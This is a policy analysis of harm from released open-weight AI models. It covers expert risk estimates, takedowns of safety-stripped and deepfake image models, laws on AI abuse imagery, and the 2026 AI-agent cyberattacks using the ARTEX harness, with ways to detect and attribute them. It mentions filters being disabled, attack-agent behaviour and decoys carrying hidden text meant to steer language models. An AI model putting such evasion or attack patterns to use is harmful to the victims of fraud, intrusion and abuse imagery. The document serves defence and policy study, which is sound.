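With such a lopsided range, the average can be far above the median. If the simulated results follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for products of uncertain factors, their average is about 8,000 deaths. A government that wants to know the expected harm should use the average.

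Rare catastrophes have a large effect on such averages. Most of the historical sources that Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the average falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The result therefore depends heavily on the probability of an event that has almost never happened.

Where there is little data, analysts have to rely on expert judgement. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed Righetti's work and gave their own estimates. For the scenario with more capable AI, their median estimate was 8,000 expected deaths a year, compared with Righetti's 14,000. This shows that the figures aren't outliers, but it only weakly confirms them, because the reviewers were responding to Righetti's analysis.

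AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (August 2025) argues that such uncertain estimates cannot justify restrictions on open models, which have large benefits, and that there was little evidence at the time that these models were materially increasing the risk of catastrophe. The case for demanding good evidence is strongest for bans. But uncertainty is not a reason to assume that the risk is at the low end of the range, and many defences need less proof. Fixing software flaws, for example, also protects people from attackers who don't use AI.

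### Correcting the estimate

Experiments can show whether expert estimates are realistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. The experts' estimates therefore suggested that the risk had already risen fivefold.

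A later trial gave a more reassuring result. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others could also use AI models from mid-2025, including some without biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI. In fact, 6.6% succeeded with the internet alone and 5.2% with AI.

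Superforecasters predicted the trial's results most accurately, and virologists least accurately. After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change was reasonable because only about nine people completed all three tasks, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit from AI, and because it did not test the much stronger models that came later. When asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made success five times as likely, the forecasters raised their estimate to 0.7%.

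For common kinds of misuse, records of real incidents can correct the estimate more directly. Suppose analysts expect 15 incidents a year and trust that figure as much as two years of data. If 24 incidents then happen in one year, the new estimate is the average of the three years:

(15 + 15 + 24) ÷ 3 = 18

Analysts shouldn't change their risk estimate much when the number of incidents differs slightly from what they expected. If incidents occur independently at an average of 15 a year, about three years in four will have between 11 and 19 by chance. Analysts also have to allow for unreported incidents. If victims report half of them, 12 reports mean about 24 incidents, and a campaign to encourage reporting could make it look as if attacks had increased.

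It is easier to count incidents than to estimate how many happened because of released models. Attackers might use an open-weight model in nine of 15 incidents, even if only five would not have happened without one. To estimate the second number, investigators need to know what the model contributed to each incident and whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

When catastrophes are rare, a period without one is weak evidence of safety. If the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, the chance of ten years without one is 98.5%. If the yearly chance is 1.05%, the chance of ten years without one is still 90%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore hardly help analysts tell Righetti's two scenarios apart, although the expected deaths differ sevenfold. They have to look for earlier signs instead, such as failed attempts, suspicious DNA orders, and trials in which novices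 start to succeed.

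## Removing copies and restricting harmful services

Nobody can delete every copy of a released model, so removal can't stop an attacker who already has one. But someone who still has to find a working copy, the right software and a set of instructions may give up, or may never learn that the model exists. Removal therefore mostly reduces how often novices try and how often they succeed. It does much less to stop a skilled group that saved the files in advance.

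How much this helps depends on the harm. One careful person with one copy might be enough for a biological attack, so removing 90% of the copies would offer little protection. By contrast, large numbers of people make sexual images of others without consent, and many of them rely on a ready-made tool. If half of them gave up, there would be far fewer victims. Most of the evidence on removal comes from this kind of abuse.

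### Where someone can act

A model usually passes through several companies before it reaches a casual user, and each of them can refuse to pass it on. The table lists the stages in order, ending with the user's own disk.

| Where | Possible action | What still works afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model repositories, such as Hugging Face | Delete the model's page | Downloaded files, new uploads, other libraries |
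| One-command registries, such as Ollama's | Drop the model from the list | Loading the file by hand |
| Application stores | Reject or remove apps | Websites and chat bots |
| Hosting companies | Stop running a site or service | Other hosts, often abroad |
| Search engines | Rank pages lower or leave them out | Direct links and forums |
| Payment companies | Refuse to handle payments | Cryptocurrency and free services |
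| Possession | Make it a crime to keep the model | Copies that the police never find |

Registries such as Ollama may matter more for casual users than repositories such as Hugging Face. 10a Labs found that 43% of the applications built on safety-stripped models mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. If Ollama removed a popular safety-stripped model, the standard installation of many such applications would immediately fail.

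App stores mostly carry services rather than model weights. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites investigations that found Apple's and Google's stores carried more than 100 "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Many of these apps run the model on the operator's own servers, so customers have no copy to keep using if the service is shut down, though someone can open another.

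Hosting companies can have an even more abrupt effect. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake pornography of real people, shut down in May 2025 after a company it depended on permanently ended its service. Search engines have a milder effect because they make fakes harder to find without taking them offline. Google reported in 2024 that changes to its rankings had cut people's exposure to explicit images by over 70% on searches for fakes of named people.

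Payment companies have had mixed success in restricting harmful services. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, conclude from earlier research that cutting off such sites' income rarely deters them for long, because they switch to obscure advertising networks or cryptocurrency. But a business that wants to keep taking card payments may change its rules instead.

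### How much the loss of one account changes

One of the accounts that compress safety-stripped models for home computers has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. The account had published 936 of the 8,164 compressed copies in the count, and it was the second largest of its kind. The three largest published 2,905, 936 and 364:

936 ÷ 8,164 ≈ 11%

(2,905 + 936 + 364) ÷ 8,164 ≈ 52%

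Removing three accounts would therefore delete about half of these copies from Hugging Face. The stripping of safeguards is spread across more accounts, 22 of which produced 31% of the original models.

The share of copies that disappears is not the share of models that disappears. Suppose, for illustration, that every model has three compressed copies and that each copy has an 11% chance of being on the deleted account. All three copies would vanish for only about one model in 750. If the chance were 52%, because the three largest accounts had gone, it would be about one in seven:

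0.11³ ≈ 0.0013

0.52³ ≈ 0.14

In practice, copies aren't spread this evenly, and a model with only one compressed copy is easier to lose. But anyone who has the original can compress it again. 10a Labs reports that copies of models from the vanished account still exist elsewhere.

Deleting a model's page stops new downloads from it and removes the instructions and user comments that helped beginners. It doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded or built into programs. Deletion can also remove too much. The third-largest account, for example, holds more than 26,000 models, the vast majority of them ordinary, so Hugging Face would do better to remove the account's few hundred safety-stripped models than to close it.

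A repository can also try to stop people from uploading a removed file again. It can compute a hash of each new upload, a short code that is the same for every identical copy of a file, and compare it with the hashes of files it has already removed. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) recommends that repositories share their lists of these hashes. This would catch people who upload an unchanged file to a new site, but compressing the model again produces a different hash. To catch altered copies, a repository would have to compare the weights themselves, which takes much more computation.

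### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The best-known attempt to withdraw a released model involved Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Stability AI released it in August 2022 with academic researchers and another company, Runway. It was one of the first good image generators that people could run on a home computer. Runway published version 1.5 that October.

The model came with a filter for explicit images that users could switch off. Few people who build on such models for forbidden purposes keep it. Wang and colleagues studied image models advertised for uses that the major libraries prohibit or restrict. Of the 1,141 that were complete models rather than add-ons, only 45 included the filter, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it.

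The developers had trained Stable Diffusion on images from LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures. LAION, a German non-profit, had compiled the list automatically from the web. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse images. Thiel mainly compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with databases of known abuse images, so he did not need to look at them. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed at least 1,008.

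LAION took the list offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. But cleaning the list did not change models already trained on it. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 wherever feasible, unless someone had added safeguards.

The abuse images were a tiny fraction of the training data, and the danger probably came mainly from the model's ability to combine what it had learned about children's appearance with what it had learned from adult pornography. Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, but many users preferred version 1.5. They already had its weights, so releasing a safer version could not stop them from using it.

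Runway deleted version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page at the end of August 2024 and gave no public reason. The model had been available for 22 months by then, eight of them after Thiel's report. Programs that fetched the weights from Runway's address stopped working until their maintainers updated the address. Volunteers put up a copy on Hugging Face under almost the same name. The deletion therefore caused some brief inconvenience, mostly to ordinary users.

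People still often use older versions of Stable Diffusion to build image models for forbidden or restricted uses. Wang and colleagues found 23,947 such models by May 2026. Of the 22,135 that named the model they were built on, 4,812 (22%) used versions 1 or 2 of Stable Diffusion. The forbidden or restricted uses include adult pornography and copyrighted cartoon characters, but 1,105 of the models fell under "minors in sexual contexts". Many of those based on Stable Diffusion date from before Runway's deletion, so we can't tell from the total whether the deletion slowed new ones. Newer families have also become popular, and one of them, Illustrious, accounts for 7,917 models. Even a complete recall of version 1.5 in 2024 would have left people with good alternatives.

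### What changed when Civitai tightened its rules

People used Civitai, a large library for image models, to share tools for imitating real individuals. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804, about 15%, were made to reproduce a particular person's likeness. Most such items are LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an existing model a new subject. Medeiros and colleagues note that as few as 20 pictures can be enough to make one. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that 80% of the models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai were LoRAs.

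Civitai introduced stricter content rules on 23 April 2025. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that the site banned all models of real people in May, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors.

Much of the material had already moved. Wang and colleagues found a burst of entries on an archive site dated 24 April, the day after the first change. The archive, which has no published content rules, mostly lists models from other libraries and points users to the files, many of which are on Hugging Face. By 2026 it still listed 997 models that Civitai had removed, 12% of the archive's models in the study. The April rules had no visible effect on new uploads to Civitai. People added 451 models made for forbidden or restricted uses in April and 446 in May.

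After the ban on models of real people, about 5,000 of them moved to Hugging Face, according to investigations cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. That is roughly one in seven of the 33,804 counted earlier on Civitai, but the comparison is loose because the two counts used different methods. Some of the rest went to other sites, and some probably remain only on private disks, where a newcomer can't find them.

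Medeiros and colleagues looked for effects of the ban in 282,154 posts on 4chan, an anonymous forum, from a community that makes fake sexual images of real people. Mentions of models, LoRAs and similar resources rose briefly in July and August 2025. The researchers suggest that sharing may have moved there from Civitai, but their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't compare the rise with normal activity before the ban.

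Their other findings suggest that inconvenience does matter. Users made 17,702 requests for someone to create an image, and only 62 of these received one in reply. The automatic labelling misses some replies, so the real number is probably higher, but most people who couldn't make such images evidently got little help from this source. Among named users, 71 moved from other roles to posting their own images, and 40 of them had first interacted with people who shared tools or gave advice. Some might have learned anyway, but removing tutorials could discourage newcomers as much as removing models does.

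Hugging Face could also do more about the archived files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories holding them had a missing or empty description. Hugging Face relies heavily on users' reports to find forbidden material, and people are unlikely to report a page that doesn't reveal what it contains. Checking the files against the archive's own list would be more effective.

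### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

None of these withdrawals has produced a visible fall in abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down, confirmed 6,310 AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) compares this with 4,512 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which the IWF recorded age and sex.

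The longer trend is less smooth. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, up 14% from 2024. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up 26,385% according to YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), which implies only 13 videos in 2024. Still images must therefore have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,600. The latest half-year figure covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), so it doesn't show whether videos are still increasing.

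The fall in still images can't be credited to Runway's deletion in August 2024 or Civitai's new rules. The IWF counts what its analysts find and assess, so the total can change when they search different sites or when offenders move from pictures to video. The total also doesn't show which model produced each image.

Reports from children are closer to a count of victims. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed someone had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been edited without AI, and the increase may partly reflect more children learning about the reporting service.

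### Laws against tools, services and images

Britain has gone furthest in targeting the models themselves. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that it is now illegal there to adapt or distribute an AI model designed to generate child sexual abuse material. Offenders face up to five years in prison. The offence, as the government announced it in February 2025, covered possessing, making or supplying such a tool.

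A ban on possession is the only measure in the table that applies to a copy someone has already downloaded. It doesn't help the police find the copy, but it lets them bring a charge if they discover it on a computer seized for another reason. It also gives people who fear prosecution a reason to delete the file. The offence covers tools made for abuse, so simply having a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 isn't a crime.

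British courts were already punishing people for AI-generated images of child abuse. In October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images.

American law gives private possession more protection. In 2024 prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children who did not exist. In February 2025 a federal judge let the charges of producing and distributing the images stand but dismissed the possession charge, ruling that the Constitution protects having such material at home. The government appealed. A US ban on just possessing the software would probably face the same objection.

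The European Union has concentrated on services. Its ban on AI nudification apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. An amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, introduced the ban in July. Companies that break the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban is only days old, so it is too early to judge how well it works. It is poorly suited to restricting people who run a model privately, because the Act's duties for users exempt purely personal activity.

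Criminal law on the images is a separate matter in the EU. IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) called in March for new rules, then being negotiated, to criminalise all forms of AI-generated abuse material. In October, the charity was still urging the EU to act.

The main US law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

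Medeiros and colleagues point out that US law covers people who post the images and platforms that host them, but not those who supply the models, add-ons and tutorials. The Act therefore doesn't affect the models and add-ons already released, but it can still help victims because a platform must take down an image regardless of which model produced it.

Some forum users have changed their behaviour because of the law. One wrote of sharing images in an encrypted messaging app because it "isn't technically covered in the law". Another said a popular maker of LoRAs distributed them only through file-sharing because he was American. Moving to private channels makes offenders harder to catch, but fewer people may then see the images or learn how to make them.

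### Whether the harm just moves elsewhere

The most common objection to removal is that users will go to another site. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether this happened after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025 and MrDeepfakes closed a week later. They followed three other sites where people share or request fake sexual images, from November 2024 to September 2025.

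The researchers used a method called a synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the two events. For each site, they combined activity in other pornographic sections into a mixture that closely followed activity in the deepfake section before the events. They then used the same mixture to predict the deepfake section's activity afterwards. The estimated effect is the gap between the predicted and actual activity.

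Activity rose on all three sites. One site's deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than predicted. On the second site, a section for AI-generated images received 103 more, but the sections for fakes and celebrities showed no significant change. A request board on 4chan received 3,294 more posts a week than predicted. The researchers read a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, and 86% asked for fake sexual images.

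This is good evidence that the two events did not suppress the activity, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase. On the first site, the rise began in mid-March, before either event. Image and video generators were also improving quickly in 2025, which would have raised activity more in the deepfake sections than in ordinary pornography. The synthetic control can't separate the effect of better generators from the effect of the law or the closure.

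The increase also looks too large to be explained by displacement alone. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts with media over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. The first site alone gained more than five times that. MrDeepfakes may have been busier near the end, and posts on different sites aren't equivalent, but much of the increase was probably new activity.

A study of the surviving sites can also miss the benefit of closing one. Suppose a site with 1,000 posts a week closes and its rivals gain 600. Total activity has fallen by 400, but measuring only the rivals would show an increase. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not measure weekly activity on MrDeepfakes before it closed, so they can't calculate the change in total activity. They also finished collecting data before platforms had to obey the 48-hour rule, and they found no sign that the three sites were taking images down. Their results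 therefore show what happened after a warning and one closure, and enforcing the rule could work better.

Past closures give some support to the view that other services will replace those that are shut down. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. When two large American sex-advertising sites closed in 2018, around the time of a new anti-trafficking law, advertisements on foreign sites increased within months. In both cases, demand continued after the closure, and others found it profitable or worthwhile to meet it.

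### Lawful users and foreign hosts

Removal can also take useful tools away from people who have done nothing wrong. Researchers use safety-stripped models to test filters and study how refusal works, and security staff use them for tasks an ordinary model might refuse. Most of the applications 10a Labs found had no clearly malicious purpose. A ban on every safety-stripped model would affect all of these uses, but a ban on models advertised for undressing a named person would affect hardly any.

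Automatic detection makes the problem worse. Experts checked a sample of the harmful uses that Wang and colleagues' AI classifier had assigned to models, and found that about 88% were correct. That is accurate enough to measure the size of a problem, but a library that deleted every model such a classifier flagged could remove thousands by mistake. People can also manipulate automatic moderation. Four developers filled their models' descriptions with politically sensitive Chinese phrases, hoping that strict sites would delete unauthorised copies.

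A researcher who tests whether a model can generate abuse material may commit a crime if the test succeeds. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised AI developers and child-protection organisations run such tests legally. Other countries that ban tools for generating this material will need a similar exception. When a dataset is removed, a cleaned replacement can limit the disruption to research. LAION released one, although researchers had to wait eight months for it.

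Enforcement is harder across borders. A government can order a company in its own territory to remove a model, but it may be unable even to identify the owner of a foreign site. Export controls on new models can't retrieve those already released. Governments have more influence over the large companies that foreign services depend on, such as app stores and card networks. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the models in their study on just two commercial services that run them for customers. Such companies are easier to identify than anonymous uploaders, and they can check requests and images on their own servers, where customers can't turn the checks off.

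### What evidence would show that removal worked

A fall in downloads from the site that removed a model isn't enough to show that removal reduced use, because users may have gone elsewhere. Researchers would need download counts from the original site and its likely replacements, starting before the removal and continuing long enough to see whether the activity returns. If the total a year later were still well below what a synthetic control predicted, that would be good evidence that removal reduced use.

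A library could also run an experiment with 200 models that it had already decided to delete. It could remove a random half first and the rest a month later, and compare how often people found and downloaded each group across all the major sites during that month. Random selection would rule out a difference caused by the first group already losing popularity. It would be wrong to delay removing models made for child abuse for such a test, but a library that needs weeks to work through a long list of other models could choose the order at random without slowing down.

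Fewer downloads might not mean fewer victims, since a few people could make most of the images. Researchers could check whether the number of victims fell by using victims' reports, adjusted for changes in how many people know about the reporting service, and surveys that ask teenagers whether anyone has faked an image of them. They could also use police records to find out when offenders obtained their tools. If most newly caught offenders had downloaded their models before a removal, the removal probably kept some people from starting to make these images.

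## Watching for misuse and acting on what is found

Many copies of a released model stay in use after it is removed, and developers can't see what people do with them. Investigators therefore have to look for misuse elsewhere, such as on victims' networks, attackers' servers and criminal forums. Signs that an attacker used AI are fairly easy to find, but showing that the model was open-weight is much harder.

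### Where misuse becomes visible

Most evidence of real harm comes from victims, who report attacks to the police, a regulator or a security agency. But victims can only report what they notice, some keep quiet to protect their reputation, and few know which software the attacker ran.

A victim's own records can suggest that an attack was automated. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) describes break-ins at South Korean financial companies in which no single request looked unusual. Only a combination of weak signs revealed the attacks: a single session opened the records of unusually many customers, the record numbers it requested changed systematically, sensitive details came back in bulk, and identical queries arrived from many addresses.

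Suppose each of these four signs appears in 1% of ordinary sessions and a bank has a million sessions a day. An alarm based on one sign would go off 10,000 times a day for innocent customers. If the signs were independent, all four would appear together by chance once in 100 million sessions, or about once every 100 days. Real signs are not fully independent, so combining them would reduce false alarms by less than this, but the reduction explains why Vehent recommends it.

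Analysts can sometimes find a model's name inside malware. In June 2025, Google found that PROMPTSTEAL, a program that the Russian hacking group APT28 used against Ukraine, sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's online service. According to Vehent, this was the first time anyone had observed malware querying a language model in real attacks. Analyzing malware works less well when attackers use AI to write ordinary malware in advance, and it doesn't work at all when they log in with stolen passwords and install nothing.

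Some of the most detailed evidence of misuse comes from attackers' mistakes, so it leaves out careful attackers. Much of this evidence concerns ARTEX, a free harness for automated break-ins that its developer published in July 2026 for testing networks' defences. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of AI agents at work because the attackers had left their control server partly exposed. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) also describes looking inside attackers' control panels.

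Defenders can set up decoy computers, known as honeypots. These have no real users, so anyone who logs in is probably an intruder. A decoy can hold false passwords and record how quickly an intruder tries them, or contain hidden text that a person would ignore but a language model might obey. The non-profit Palisade Research has run decoys of this kind since 2024. Decoys help track trends because they record attacks that nobody would have reported. But they mostly catch people who attack indiscriminately, and they rarely show which model was used.

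Companies that run open-weight models as an online service can monitor their customers just as the provider of a closed model can. Tse and colleagues consider the platforms that distribute models and those who deploy them the main remaining places to check who users are and monitor what they do. An attacker can avoid these checks by running the model privately or finding a host that keeps no records.

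Cloud computing providers don't normally inspect what customers run on their machines, but they know who paid, how many chips the customer used and where the traffic went. Vehent cites Google's finding that a group linked to China had installed open-weight models inside cloud accounts it had broken into, so an unexplained bill for AI chips is worth investigating. Chip use alone doesn't show misuse, though, because ordinary chatbots run on the same chips. Amazon executives told DiMolfetta that attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces (*Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, 2026).

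Criminal markets show what attackers will pay for, including stolen data, resold access to closed models, and chatbots advertised as having no limits. The advertisements can give early warning, but sellers exaggerate, and product names don't reliably identify the underlying model. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold as versions of "WormGPT" and found that one ran on Grok, a closed model from xAI, and the other on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral.

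Tse and colleagues also recommend using misuse of closed models to infer what people might be doing with open ones. Anthropic reports on its *Frontier Red Team* page that its highest-risk users stand out by the techniques they request, and predicts that the harnesses they build will become a better sign of risk. Inferring from closed models to open ones has limits, because people who expect a provider to catch them have the most reason to choose a model that nobody monitors.

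### The attacks of autumn 2026

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 22 September 2026) reported that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because of widely available harnesses "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

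The NCSC gave no count, so the size of the rise is unknown. It named ARTEX as the harness receiving the most attention and listed five others. It said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. In its view, the harnesses let attackers work faster and search more thoroughly at low cost, but don't give them new abilities. The harnesses are noisy for now, which makes them easy to detect.

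Figures from Japan give a better idea of scale. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring:

830 ÷ 16 ≈ 52 reports a day

200 ÷ 30 ≈ 7 reports a day

The daily rate was almost eight times as high, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. The number of separate attacks may have risen less, because a break-in at one supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports. Some reports may also be about break-ins from earlier months.

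On 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had been using AI agents against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The FBI lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered passwords as typical signs of an AI agent. It did not identify the agencies attacked or the attackers (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026), or give the number of incidents (ThreatRoundup, *FBI*, 2026).

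An earlier FBI alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), said that ARTEX had been misused since at least August and that attackers had stolen the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In some other attacks, intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

Such speed lets one group attack many targets, but most attempts may fail. CrowdStrike found that a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a successful break-in at only nine of them.

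### Open-weight models or AI in general

These reports are good evidence that attackers now use AI agents regularly and can reach more targets with them. They provide much less evidence about open-weight models. The Japanese total doesn't separate attacks by model, and the FBI describes harnesses and behaviour. The NCSC mentions both open models and resold access but doesn't say how many attackers used each.

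The South Korean case is better documented. Vehent reports that the attackers mainly used the open-weight DeepSeek v4.1-flash, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in supporting roles, and concludes that they didn't need the most advanced models. However, AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that the suspect also used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's closed models, but users can connect it to others, so we can't tell from this report whether the suspect used a closed model.

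The attackers also didn't have to run DeepSeek's model privately, because the company offers its models through an online service, where it can close a customer's account. Vapor Panda's campaign is just as ambiguous, since CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says the group used DeepSeek and another commercial model.

The new harness, ARTEX, may explain the timing of the autumn attacks better than any new model does. It came out in July, attackers were misusing it by August, and it works with whichever model the user connects. But GLM-5.3 also came out in August, so the dates alone can't show whether the harness or the model explains the timing. Harnesses are part of the released stock too, so the attacks are fairly strong evidence that the stock as a whole is adding to risk, even though we don't know how much of that risk comes from open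 weights.

### Why the model is hard to identify

Investigators can seldom tell which model produced an attack, because two models connected to the same harness can send much the same commands. Many programs identify themselves to a server with a label called a user agent, but in one campaign that Microsoft investigated, the labels were those of common programming tools such as curl. The word "artex" in a label identifies the harness at best, and the FBI warns that attackers may change their labels to reassuring words such as "authorized". The behavioural fingerprints that researchers use to compare models don't help much either, because they require answers to chosen prompts and investigators can't prompt an attacker's private model.

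Misuse of a closed service leaves more evidence than misuse of a downloaded model because the provider has accounts and records of requests. Vehent notes that OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks by October 2025. Nobody could compile a similar list for downloaded models, so a count of known cases will exaggerate the share that involved closed ones. Suppose attackers use closed models in 100 attacks and private copies of open-weight models in another 100. If investigators identify the model in 40% of the closed cases and 5% of the open ones, they will record 40 attacks with closed models and five with open ones.

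News coverage also affects which incidents are reported and how. Once the South Korean break-ins were in the news, security teams knew to search for ARTEX, and victims had a reason to mention AI. Coverage may also lead people to suspect an attack where there was none. Skinner notes that officials attributed most of the autumn's widespread US technology outages to technical faults, although the Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident.

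An increase in reporting could explain the whole rise in Japan only if victims reported no more than about one in eight breaches in the spring and almost all of them in October. Many breaches go unnoticed, but such a sudden change in reporting is unlikely, so at least part of the rise is probably real.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The simplest way to test whether a rise in reports reflects more break-ins is to apply the same detection rule to old and new records. Suppose 100 companies have kept their network records since the spring, and a search for signs of AI agents finds break-ins at two of them in April and 16 in October. Greater willingness to report could not have caused that increase. If reports had risen eightfold but the search found break-ins at 12 companies in April and 16 in October, greater attention would explain most of the rise in reports. The rule should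 look for behaviour such as rapid changes to failed requests, because a search for "artex" would find nothing from before July.

Decoys that have run unchanged since the spring would provide an independent check. Investigators could also sort incidents by the date of the break-in. If greater attention caused most of the increase, many of October's reports should concern older break-ins that victims had only just found or decided to disclose.

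Other tests could show whether an attacker used a private copy of a model or an online service. The settings on a captured control server normally include the address where the harness sends its requests. If investigators have only network records, they could compare the timing of the attack with the service's outages. An attacker who relies on DeepSeek's online service has to stop or switch models when it goes down, but one with a private copy can continue. A single pause could be a coincidence, but a campaign that stopped during five outages almost certainly depended on the service.

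Even if the attackers used a private copy, it may have made little difference. Researchers could test this by rebuilding the target system and running the same harness with several models. If an open-weight model from 2024 did equally well, the recent releases probably added little. This is plausible in the South Korean case, because the attackers got in by changing record numbers in their requests, which exploits a type of flaw that Vehent says engineers have been reporting for twenty years.

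Security agencies could also fully investigate a random sample of incidents and publish how many involved an open-weight model, a closed model, no AI, or a model they couldn't identify. Random selection would prevent the most publicised attacks from dominating the results. Even a large "unknown" share would be useful to publish, because it would show that the known cases are weak evidence of how often each type of model is used.

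### A 90-day response to a dangerous model

Evidence will sometimes show that a released model is more dangerous than its developer believed. Tse and colleagues' November 2026 framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and suspends the release of red ones. If a model moves into the red zone after release, they write, "mitigation must shift to ecosystem-level responses". For this ecosystem of libraries, hosts and users, the framework suggests measures such as tracing derivatives and sharing early warnings, but it sets no timetable.

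In a hypothetical case, an open-weight model has been public for six months. Its developer had found that it completed a simulated network attack in 5% of attempts, but an outside researcher now reports a 40% success rate after adding a better harness and training the model a little further.

| Days | Action | Main people responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Confirm the result | The developer and a government tester, working separately |
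| 5–21 | Warn defenders privately | A national cybersecurity agency |
| 21–30 | Delist the most dangerous derivatives | Model libraries and hosting companies |
| 30 | Publish detection signs | The agency and security companies |
| 30–75 | Retest other derivatives | Government and independent testers |
| 75–90 | Review the response | Everyone involved, with an outside chair |

To confirm the result, each team runs the adapted model 20 times. If the true success rate were still 5%, eight or more successes would happen by chance only about three times in a million. The teams should also try the best alternative model with the same harness. If that model does equally well, the harness is the main problem, and removing one model would achieve little.

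The private warnings should go first to people who can fix something, such as the makers of the software under attack. Every extra recipient increases the chance of a leak. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the warning, the overall risk is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with 100. The agency can warn more people once the first group has had time to act.

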